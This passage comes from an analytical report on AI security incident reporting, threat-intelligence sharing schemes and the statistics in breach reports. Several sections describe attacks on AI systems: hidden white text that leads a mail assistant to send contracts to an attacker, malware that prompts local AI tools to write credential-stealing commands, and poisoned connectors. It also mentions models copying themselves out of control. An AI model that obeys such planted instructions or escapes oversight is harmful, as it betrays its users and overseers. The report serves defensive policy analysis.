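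An event that is both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident may need two reports. According to the National Law Review, companies following the practices should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, focusing on the unauthorised actions and the reasons for them. The victim's report would probably describe a break-in much like any other. Matching the two reports could be as hard as matching AI companies' logs with victims' records.

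TechRadar's main complaint is that the practices neglect victims. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. None of the outside companies affected was doing that at the time. The practices recommend monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but TechRadar says they omit the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Records of their use are often the only ones a victim controls. TechRadar also says OpenAI took 84 days to notify one victim.

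The author's company stands to gain if more firms worry about this, but the point about access records is sound. The complaint about victims is only partly fair, because the practices ask companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target. They also ask companies to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. The transcripts would show what the agent did and often why, so a victim who received them promptly would know far more than a responder normally learns about an AI-enabled attack.

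The practices may influence more companies than they were written for. The National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If insurers asked every customer how many control incidents it had suffered, they might collect more consistent figures than a voluntary scheme would.

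### What the UK, the EU and China require

The US frameworks mostly encourage organisations to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck from an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes this ongoing sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a government authority. Normally only reporting is legally required, and the requirement usually depends on the harm or disruption, not on whether AI was involved.

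The UK divides the subject between the NCSC, which helps victims and advises on AI-enabled attacks, and the AI Security Institute, which tests what advanced models can do, including in hacking. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, has thirteen voluntary principles for protecting AI systems. It roughly corresponds to NIST's Secure column and has no counterpart to Thwart.

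China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee first issued in September 2024, covers both kinds of threat in one list of risks. The list includes attacks that mislead a model, poisoned data and stolen models, as well as the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, write malicious code and send phishing emails. The September 2025 version puts more emphasis on preventing loss of control. Like the Profile, the framework is guidance and doesn't require anyone to submit evidence.

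The EU goes furthest towards compulsory reporting. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. As its rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, providers of those systems must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers who sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including one in which the model copies itself out of the company's control.

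The leaked contracts would probably not count as a serious incident under the AI Act. If the leak were significant enough and the manufacturer were in a sector covered by NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, the manufacturer would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The notification must include indicators of compromise where available, and a final report must give the likely type of threat or root cause. National authorities send anonymised summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months.

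NIS2 could therefore bring both kinds of attack into one set of official records. But it doesn't require anyone to record whether the attacker used AI or whether the target was an AI system, so the manufacturer could truthfully report a malicious email as the cause without mentioning the assistant.

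## Who pools incident reports and threat intelligence?

Network defenders have been pooling threat intelligence for more than 25 years. Most AI companies and AI security researchers started in 2024 or later. The US government has added one scheme and promised another. Most of these schemes collect evidence about only one of the two kinds of threat.

### How an ISAC works

Suppose the manufacturer whose mail assistant leaked eleven contracts belongs to its industry's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) and decides to report the attack. The work goes roughly as Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, describe it for threat intelligence in general:

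1. An analyst picks the attacker's traces out of the logs, such as the fake supplier's address and the address that received the contracts.
2. The analyst matches the events to standard names, such as ATT&CK's number for phishing, and adds anything known about the attacker.
3. The analyst removes the clerk's name, the company's name and anything else that would identify the victim.
4. The analyst converts the result into a format that other members' software can read, usually STIX, the standard format for threat intelligence.
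5. The ISAC sends it out, and other members search their own mail logs for the two addresses.

The manufacturer does most of this work and gets no immediate benefit, because its contracts have already been stolen. Members share anyway, mainly because attackers reuse their methods while each victim sees only its own case. If the intruder wrote to forty firms over two weeks and the first victim reported it on the second day, many of the others could block the address in time. The manufacturer might receive a similar warning from another member next month.

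The process suits AI-enabled attacks fairly well but works less well for attacks on AI systems, because the next attacker would probably reword the hidden paragraph. Other members would benefit more from learning that the assistant could send attachments to strangers without approval.

### Schemes already running

The Cyber Threat Alliance is like an ISAC for security companies. Its members exchange indicators of compromise and, through a programme called Early Share, research they haven't yet published. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, reports that one member, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week. Brown works for Trinity Cyber and wrote the article for the Alliance's website, so it is partly an advertisement, but it shows the volume a mature scheme can handle. The Alliance's indicators would cover many AI-enabled attacks,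 though they rarely record whether the attacker used AI. Brown mentions attackers' use of AI as a reason to share faster but doesn't discuss attacks on AI systems.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which opened in September 2024, is the nearest equivalent for attacks on AI systems. Companies report incidents through a website, and a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the reports cover the affected model or data, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was noticed. It compares the scheme to one that MITRE runs for aviation safety. The reports use STIX, so network defenders can load them into tools they already have. The financial industry's ISAC was one of the project's 15 partners.

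A case study that MITRE published at the same time shows why incident reports are useful even when a vulnerability list fails. For seven months, unknown attackers exploited a flaw in Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many computers. They stole information and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion in computing time. Security scans didn't look for the flaw because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. A report from the first victim could have warned the others even while the flaw's status was disputed.

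Outsiders can't tell how many companies use the MITRE scheme. In June 2025, nine months after the scheme opened, Bieringer and colleagues still listed news and research papers as the main sources of MITRE's public case studies. Contributors may be exchanging confidential reports that never become case studies, but there is no public sign that they exchange many.

Organizations can also share information with CISA voluntarily through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings together agencies, companies and foreign partners. In a playbook published in January, CISA (2025) explains how partners can share incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, which protections apply, and what it will do with the information.

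The AI companies' own scheme is much more exclusive. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the June 2026 congressional testimony of its director, Meserole (2026). All its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

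- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in advanced models, such as jailbreaks and openings for data poisoning.
- **Threats:** attempts to get unauthorised access to the models or manipulate them, including likely attackers and technical indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The first two categories cover attacks on AI systems. AI-enabled attacks fall mainly under the third, which concerns what a model could do for an attacker more than what attackers have done. Anthropic's record of the GTG-1002 group would be hard to classify. The group targeted other people's networks, so on a strict reading it would count as a threat only if it also manipulated the model to get past its safeguards. The companies can still tell each other about such a group.

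The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It has not published the number of exchanges. Only members receive the information, so a hospital's security team, for example, gets none of it directly. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies.

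### Gold Eagle

The US government's newest scheme collects reports of software flaws rather than of incidents. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI models had begun to find flaws at a scale officials had not seen before.

The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes legal advice for businesses. AI developers and critical infrastructure operators report flaws that AI has found. Gold Eagle checks that each flaw is real, merges duplicates and sends them for repair through VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform that already handles ordinary vulnerability reports. Engineers from government and industry then decide what to fix first.

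Merging duplicate reports could save a lot of work. Suppose five banks use AI to scan the same free software library and all find the same three flaws. A clearinghouse should send the library's volunteers three checked reports instead of 15 unchecked ones, some of which may be mistaken.

The White House declined to name the participants. It told Gold that they included "open-source software partners", while National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said they included developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The first phrase suggests volunteers who maintain a small program and the second suggests companies like Meta, so these could be very different groups.

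Gold Eagle should make AI-enabled attacks harder by getting flaws fixed before attackers' models find them. It doesn't collect evidence about the attacks, and according to Mondaq, companies should keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels. Gold Eagle could presumably accept a report of a coding error in an AI agent's software if another AI found the error. The mail assistant's tendency to follow hidden instructions would be a poor fit because nobody has a patch for it.

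### The AI-ISAC and SAFE

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told three bodies to set up an AI-ISAC: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and there was no timeline, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. He called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). As of early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have launched the center.

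An ISAC for AI would be the first for a technology instead of an industry. Cybersecurity Dive expects it to help AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn others about sophisticated phishing, malware that acts by itself and vulnerabilities in AI models. Those warnings would cover both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems.

People seem to disagree about who the center is for. The Action Plan calls for information to flow across all critical infrastructure sectors, which suggests that a bank or a power company could use the center. In *AI Integrity* (2026), a report for the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne want an AI-ISAC in which the leading AI developers and the national security agencies warn each other. Their main concern is attackers who secretly alter a model, for example by poisoning its training data. The manufacturer would not be included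 in that version. An August proposal, described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), aims to protect models and data centres by making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as lead agency. That could also lead the center to focus more on AI companies.

While the government was deciding, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed a different scheme. On 4 August 2026 it published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses and notify anyone affected. Reviewers would then examine the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, its tools and the people monitoring it. They could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for everyone else. According to Infosecurity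 Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft also calls for independent governance so that no single vendor could control the findings.

In the mail-assistant case, SAFE might publish a harmless test email containing white text and advise companies to require approval before an assistant sends attachments to a new address. Companies could use the test and the advice even if the next attacker used different words.

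Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that near misses will be SAFE's most valuable material. An agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, but other companies with similar agents would want to know about it. Krell also thinks vulnerability disclosure is poorly suited to such cases. SAFE would cover attacks on AI systems and AI control incidents, but it's unclear whether it would cover a criminal who uses AI to break into a company's ordinary network.

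| Scheme | Who runs it | What people submit | Who sees it | Main kind of threat | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Threat Alliance | Member security companies | Indicators, unpublished research | Members | Ordinary attacks, including AI-enabled ones | One member reports thousands of indicators a week |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | MITRE | Incidents involving AI systems | Trusted contributors | Attacks on AI systems | No count of reports |
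| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI companies | Jailbreaks, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Members | Attacks on AI systems, and potential for misuse | A general progress update |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA, Department of War | Software flaws found by AI | Participants, then software suppliers | Flaws that AI-enabled attackers could use | No figures |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | DHS and two other bodies | Undecided | Undecided | Both | None |
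| SAFE (proposed) | An independent body | Incidents and near misses | Confidential, with public lessons | Attacks on AI systems, control incidents | Draft principles |

The AI-ISAC, which doesn't exist yet, is the only one of the six that seems designed to collect evidence of both kinds of threat.

### How highly experts rate information sharing

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks information sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security. The think tank RAND and the AI security company Irregular produced the agenda, drawing on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Researchers interviewed five of the experts at the start. Fourteen scored possible projects for importance in a workshop, and seven others estimated how much effort each project would take.

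The two ranks actually belong to different projects. Gekker and colleagues combined three related ideas under one heading, and their scores differ a lot.

| Original project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| A new organisation for sharing, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended procedures for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

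Government intelligence sharing ranked second in importance, and an AI-ISAC ranked seventh. The cost-effectiveness rank is for the modest proposal to write procedures, which rose from seventh to sixth when the researchers removed a project already on the importance list.

Gekker and colleagues calculated a project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its importance by the effort it requires, then by the number of existing efforts plus one. For example, a project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 10 scores 4 if nobody is working on it and 1 if three groups already are. The formula assumes that every group working on a problem contributes equally.

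The combined penalty for effort and existing work, calculated back from the scores, is roughly nine times larger for an AI-ISAC than for written procedures. The experts may have thought an ISAC much harder to build, the researchers may have found more groups already trying to build one, or both. Either way, the agenda supports agreeing on procedures soon more strongly than it supports founding another organisation.

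A few top scores can also decide the importance ranks, because Gekker and colleagues converted the top score of 5 to 100 points and a score of 4 to only 10. If one person had given government intelligence sharing a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped from second to about fifth.

The agenda discloses several conflicts of interest. Three of its authors, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. Lahav and Nevo founded the company and own shares in it, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

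The disclosure lists recommendations that could bring these companies business, including red-teaming specifications, audit protocols and rules for agents. Information sharing isn't on the list, so the conflicts of interest probably affect that result less than the others. RAND also gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for signs of influence.

### Why companies hold back

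Vasan and colleagues cite a measurement study which found that 67% of security vendors analyse threats but only 17% share intelligence. At most about a quarter of the vendors that analyse threats therefore also share intelligence. These figures cover companies that sell security products, and AI companies and victims might share more or less.

Vasan and colleagues think the gap reflects how hard it is to turn raw evidence into something fit to share. They surveyed 18 people at five organisations who do this routinely, mostly by hand. Seventeen said the risk of exposing sensitive information was a challenge, 13 had trouble separating the attacker's traces from normal activity, and 10 had trouble matching events to standard techniques.

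Vasan and colleagues also tested whether three language models could help, using 49 malware samples and five real attack campaigns replayed in a controlled network. The models removed nearly all of a victim's identifying details when told to put privacy first, but they recovered only a fraction of the attacker's traces. They also had difficulty telling the attacker's servers from the victim's, which is a serious problem when other people use the warning to decide what to block. Newer models may do better, but for now an analyst would still need to check every report.

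Sharing is difficult, but competition probably discourages it too, because many security companies sell threat intelligence and have little reason to give it away. Gekker and colleagues also worry about members who take information without contributing any. Other sectors deal with this by charging membership fees and giving access only to members who report. Early Share works partly because members pass on research shortly before they publish it, so they give up little. The Frontier Model Forum's six members compete fiercely but still exchange jailbreaks, presumably because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on the others' too.

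Under antitrust law, competitors who pool information risk looking like a cartel. This is perhaps the easiest obstacle to overcome, because sharing schemes can exclude prices and product plans, and a neutral body can hold the data so that companies never see each other's records. US competition authorities said in a 2014 policy statement that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information need not be a problem, and the Forum reports that its arrangements comply with antitrust law.

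**Liability.** A company that admits to an incident may face lawsuits or regulatory action. The main US protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share cyber threat information and defensive measures, and gives them some protection from antitrust claims and regulators. Congress has recently extended the act only for months at a time, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). The latest extension was due to end on 30 September 2026, so companies sharing after that date would first need to check whether Congress had renewed it. If the act lapsed, Mondaq advised companies to look for protection in the contracts and policies governing each scheme.

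The act also fits some kinds of AI evidence better than others. A malicious address is plainly threat information, but it is less clear that an account of an agent's strange behaviour or a customer's chat log would count. The Frontier Model Forum has called for clearer protections for companies that share such material responsibly.

Companies have already lost another protection. For years, they discussed threats with the government through an advisory council whose rules shielded them from antitrust and regulatory exposure. This summer, CISA replaced the council with a framework called ANCHOR-CI, which has an initial two-year term, according to Edwards (2026), *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. The new charter omits this shield, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.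 Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, said that industry leaders had relied on the shield to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

**Classification.** Intelligence agencies may know which foreign group is trying to steal a model but be unable to tell the company. Security clearances take a long time to get and in practice go only to US citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. Agencies can get around this with "tear-line" reports, which contain a less secret version of the findings that people without clearance can read. These reports leave out details that would help readers judge how good the evidence is.

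**Trust.** In June 2026, the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models for 18 days. Anthropic disputed the reason, calling the trigger a narrow jailbreak. An AI company now has to consider whether it will lose a product if it voluntarily reports a jailbreak to the government. SAFE's backers say it would focus on learning instead of blame or enforcement, and a private body can make that promise more easily than a government.

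Companies also have to trust that the scheme is secure, because a collection of everybody's weaknesses is an obvious target. Over the summer, DHS was investigating an intrusion into the network it uses to share sensitive information with states, local governments and companies, according to *DHS Launches Probe Into HSIN Cyber Incident* (Edwards, 2026). Sources couldn't say who was responsible or whether the intruder had taken anything.

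### Would a fusion center help or add another silo?

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to deal with both secrecy and trust. Staff from government and AI companies would have clearance to use its secure buildings and computers. Intelligence agencies would tell the companies how hostile groups are trying to use their models. The companies would supply suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and what they know about their models' dangerous abilities.

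Hersman mainly argues that no existing body can pool this information. The Frontier Model Forum includes the companies but lacks classified intelligence, and ISACs deal mostly with unclassified cybersecurity information. Export-control law makes the problem worse for weapons. A company could break the law by sharing a finding about a pathogen, so it is safer saying nothing. A formal center could settle who may receive such findings and perhaps offer legal protection to companies that share them.

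To address distrust, Hersman would forbid the use of shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, keep identifiable user logs out, and give companies a share in running the center. These rules are sensible, but companies would have to trust the government to follow them. A regulator that learned of a serious danger through the center would be under a lot of pressure to act on it. The June dispute happened without any such center, and limits on the use of shared data probably would not have stopped the government from withdrawing a model it thought dangerous.

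Critics could reasonably ask whether the field needs another organisation. A company that has an AI incident may already have to consider reporting it to its industry's ISAC, MITRE's scheme and CISA. SAFE and the AI-ISAC would add two more, and since October NIST and the NSA have also asked for reports of control incidents and near misses. Each has its own membership rules and legal terms. Gekker and colleagues point out that few people understand both machine learning and cybersecurity, so every new body also competes for the same few analysts. Andersen said one reason for taking time over the AI-ISAC was to avoid industry later wanting "a separate, parallel group", but industry proposed SAFE six months later.

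Government agencies are not well coordinated either. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, but the White House has left CISA out of public discussions of a new AI task force whose stated goals include protecting Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Experts think this could make it hard for the task force to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

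Hersman responds to the complaint about duplication by proposing that the center start with biological threats, work closely with ISACs and leave existing cybersecurity channels alone. There is a good case for a new body to handle biological threats, because an unclassified exchange with dozens of members can't safely hold intelligence on a weapons programme.

The case for using the center to bridge the split between network defenders and AI security researchers is much weaker. Hersman considers cyberattacks comparatively well covered and wants the center to look beyond them. Few people in either group would have clearance to enter it. If AI companies began sending their best evidence on AI-enabled intrusions there, ordinary defenders could find that evidence harder to get, unless the center regularly issued tear-line versions. An AI company that caught another group like GTG-1002 should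 therefore send the addresses and file fingerprints to an ISAC or CISA at the same time as it sends anything secret to the center.

Having separate bodies would do less harm if a company could write one report and send the relevant parts to each. MITRE's use of STIX is a start, and Gekker and colleagues recommend extending STIX and ATT&CK to cover AI before creating anything new. The Forum also says it wants its arrangements to work with other reporting schemes. A shared format would be much cheaper than a new center, and the manufacturer's analyst would have to remove the clerk's name only once.

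## How far do joint assessments make the two comparable?

Several organisations publish joint assessments, which are reports that cover both AI-enabled attacks and attacks on AI systems. Someone who reads about both in one document will naturally want to know which is more common or does more damage. The figures can answer that only if they meet five requirements:

- **A shared unit.** Both figures count the same kind of thing, such as breached organisations. Nobody can usefully compare ten banned accounts with ten breaches.
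- **A known denominator.** The publisher gives the total as well as the count, so that "50 attacks" becomes "50 out of 1,000".
- **A common measure of severity.** One scale covers both a stolen password and a manipulated chatbot.
- **A stated standard of proof.** The publisher explains what evidence it needs before it records that an attacker used AI, or that someone attacked an AI system outside a laboratory.
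- **The same period.** Attackers' tools change quickly. ARTEX came out in July 2026, so figures for that spring and that autumn describe different conditions.

None of six prominent reports meets all five for both kinds of attack. IBM's annual survey of breach costs probably comes closest.

### One campaign, five counts

Suppose the intruder in the mail-assistant example sent the supplier email to forty firms. Ten of them used one of two assistant products that obeyed the white text. Three of those ten eventually worked out what had happened, and one told a journalist.

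| Source | What it counts | Its count | Kind of attack it would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's misuse report | Banned accounts | 0 or 1 | AI-enabled |
| Breach report | Confirmed breaches | Up to 3 | Either, or just "phishing" |
| Vulnerability database | Flawed products | 0 to 2 | Attack on an AI system |
| News-based incident database | Events in the news | 1 | Whichever the journalist emphasised |
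| Survey of companies | "Yes" answers | Up to 3 | Mostly attacks on AI systems |

All of these counts could be correct, but someone who added the highest ones together would count one campaign as ten events and still miss seven of the ten firms that lost documents.

The table also shows why it is hard to say which kind of attack is more common. The chatbot's provider could record one AI-enabled attack and no attacks on AI systems. The survey could record three attacks on AI systems and no AI-enabled ones, because the victims can't tell that a chatbot wrote the email.

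The sources would measure severity differently too. A vulnerability record might rate the assistant's flaw from 0 to 10, Anthropic would score the intruder's account from 0 to 100, and a survey would ask the manufacturer what the breach cost in dollars.

### Expert judgement on how much AI contributed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the least tied to commercial interests of the six. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, and the writers had full discretion over its content, though the reviewers included staff from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

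The cyber section takes four types of threat and judges how much AI contributed to each trend between 2024 and 2025.

| Threat | Trend | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Likely |
| Stealing data and passwords | Increase | Limited, and probably secondary to other factors |
| Developing attacks | Increase | Some, but probably secondary to other factors |

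This approach is sensible because it separates the claim that attacks rose from the claim that AI caused the rise. Security companies often treat the two as a single claim.

The figures behind the trends are a mixture, though. For data theft, Bengio and colleagues cite a 92.7% rise in the volume of data stolen by ten ransomware families, a 23% rise in attempts to steal credentials, and an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks. They also cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. The two 87% figures come from different publishers and measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

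Attacks on AI systems get one box of a few paragraphs, which describes prompt injection, corrupted databases and tampering (interfering with a model's development to change how it behaves later). The box has no counts or trends, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Readers can't use the section to compare the two kinds of attack, and Bengio and colleagues don't suggest that they can.

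The joint assessments also describe uncertainty in both kinds of evidence. Incident reports and threat intelligence rarely show whether AI or something unrelated caused an increase in attacks, and better detection can look like an increase. Tests of models' hacking skills can overstate those skills if the models saw the test questions in training, or understate them if the testers fail to bring out everything the models can do. Outsiders using better scaffolding reportedly drew more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

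The stated gaps all concern AI-enabled attacks. The shortage of records about attacks on AI systems isn't on the list, presumably because the section was mainly about attackers who use AI.

### What Verizon's 31% counts

Verizon, a US telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes an annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition analyses more than 31,000 incidents and more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. Of the six reports, this one has the best denominator for percentages. The breaches come from whoever shared their cases, so they aren't a random sample of breaches worldwide, but a percentage of them still has a clear meaning.

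The best-known percentage is 31, the share of breaches that began when an attacker exploited a software vulnerability. This was the first time in 19 years of reports that it had been the most common way in. Verizon called this "vulnerability exploitation in an AI world" in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

Verizon's 31% figure covers all breaches in which attackers exploited a vulnerability, with or without AI, about 6,800 in total. ThaiCERT wrongly reported in a headline that AI-assisted attacks featured in 31% of breaches. The headline of Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* makes a similar mistake.

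There is also some evidence that the change could have happened without AI. TechInformed reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found exploits were already the most common way in during its 2024 investigations, at 33%, compared with 16% for stolen credentials. Exploits therefore led in Mandiant's cases a year before they led in Verizon's. The difference probably has more to do with whose breaches each company sees.

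Verizon's direct evidence on attackers' use of AI comes from a separate study it conducted with Anthropic. That study covered 793 threat actors, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap*, and they applied AI to an average of 15 techniques, according to TeckNexus' *Verizon’s 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Two weeks later, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) published their study of 832 banned accounts, and they say some of the same results went into Verizon's report. The two studies should therefore count as one piece of evidence. The counts probably differ because Anthropic used a different cut-off date or filter for each.

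Nobody can match the 793 actors to the 22,000 breaches, because Anthropic saw the attackers and Verizon's contributors saw the victims. Verizon therefore cannot calculate what share of the breaches involved AI.

Verizon also found that staff use of unapproved AI tools is now the third most common non-malicious insider action in data-loss incidents, according to News Times (2026). This matters to a company trying to keep its source code private, but it isn't evidence about attacks on AI systems because no attacker is involved.

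### What CrowdStrike's 89% counts

CrowdStrike sells security software and monitors its customers' networks for intruders. Its *2026 Global Threat Report*, which covers 2025, draws on that monitoring and on the company's tracking of 281 named adversaries. It reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in a year.

This figure counts all attacks by groups that have adopted AI, whether or not they used it in a particular attack. Suppose a gang broke into 100 companies in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and at some point asked a chatbot to translate a batch of phishing emails. All 189 break-ins would count towards the total, including those where nobody received a translated email.

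The figure could also rise because more groups adopt AI. For example, two gangs might each carry out 100 attacks a year, with one using AI in 2024 and both using it in 2025. If CrowdStrike counts whichever groups use AI in each year, attacks by AI-enabled adversaries double from 100 to 200, even though neither gang has attacked more often. Following the same groups through both years would avoid this problem, but analysts are more likely to notice AI use by a group that attacks a lot, so the chosen groups would tend to be ones whose activity was growing anyway. CrowdStrike (2026) doesn't explain in its blog post on the report which method it used.

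One group could account for much of the rise. Famous Chollima, CrowdStrike's name for a North Korean operation that gets fake IT workers hired by foreign companies, uses AI to create false identities and to do the jobs. Its activity more than doubled in 2025. AI may well have helped it grow, but the North Korean government may also have decided to send more people.

The most useful missing number is the change in attacks by groups not known to use AI. The 89% rise would be much less striking if attacks by those groups had risen by 60% than if they had fallen. Attacks seem to have been rising generally, since CrowdStrike also reported a 38% rise in intrusions linked to China and a 37% rise in intrusions into cloud systems. CrowdStrike announced the 89% without the number of attacks behind it, so the increase could be from 100 to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

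Journalists simplified the claim further. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* opens by reporting that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* listed an 89% surge in "AI-enabled cyber threats" among the findings of a later CrowdStrike report that covers a different period. The 89% appears to be the February figure repeated.

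The category "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" may not last much longer, because it may now cover all attacks. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks it is now safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

The 89% figure still shows that groups CrowdStrike knows to use AI became much more active among the victims it can see, as one would expect if AI saves attackers time. CrowdStrike's analysts conclude that AI mainly improves established methods.

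A newer CrowdStrike figure needs even more care. On the web page for its August *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) reports that AI agents trigger 2.5 times as many "detection leads" as people do. A lead is an event that might deserve a closer look. CrowdStrike identifies more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 alerts a year, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That is roughly one alert for every 140,000 leads. Customers' own programming agents presumably trigger many leads while doing legitimate work, so the ratio is very weak evidence of how many attackers use agents.

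### One attack under two headings

In August 2025, attackers uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, to a public store of code packages. Once installed, the packages looked for AI tools such as Claude or Gemini on the victim's computer and prompted them to write commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code.

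The *Global Threat Report* puts this case under "AI-enhanced threats", among attackers' uses of AI. In the press release for the report, CrowdStrike (2026) cites more than 90 organisations, apparently the same ones, as evidence that AI is "the new attack surface". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the attacker used the victim's own AI tool. But anyone who collected AI-enabled attacks from the report and attacks on AI systems from the press release would count these organisations twice.

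The press release also makes the stronger claim that attackers exploited AI tools at all of these organisations. The report establishes only that the organisations were running the code, and some of them may not have had an AI tool for it to use.

CrowdStrike describes other attacks on AI systems as individual cases. In one, a fake copy of a connector that lets AI agents send email through the Postmark service forwarded users' emails to the attacker who published it. In another, a phishing email carried hidden text meant to confuse the AI that sorts suspicious mail. CrowdStrike adds that such tricks haven't worked consistently at scale. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) also reported that North Korean groups had poisoned 131 packages that developers use to build AI systems. CrowdStrike therefore gives a percentage for AI-enabled attacks, but counts of customers and packages, plus individual cases,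 for attacks on AI systems.

Google has gone further towards describing both in one document. Its threat intelligence group publishes a quarterly AI Threat Tracker that combines Mandiant's investigations, its own tracking of attackers, and data from Google's platforms. The May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), has parts called "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target". Its appendix labels the findings with techniques from both ATLAS and ATT&CK.

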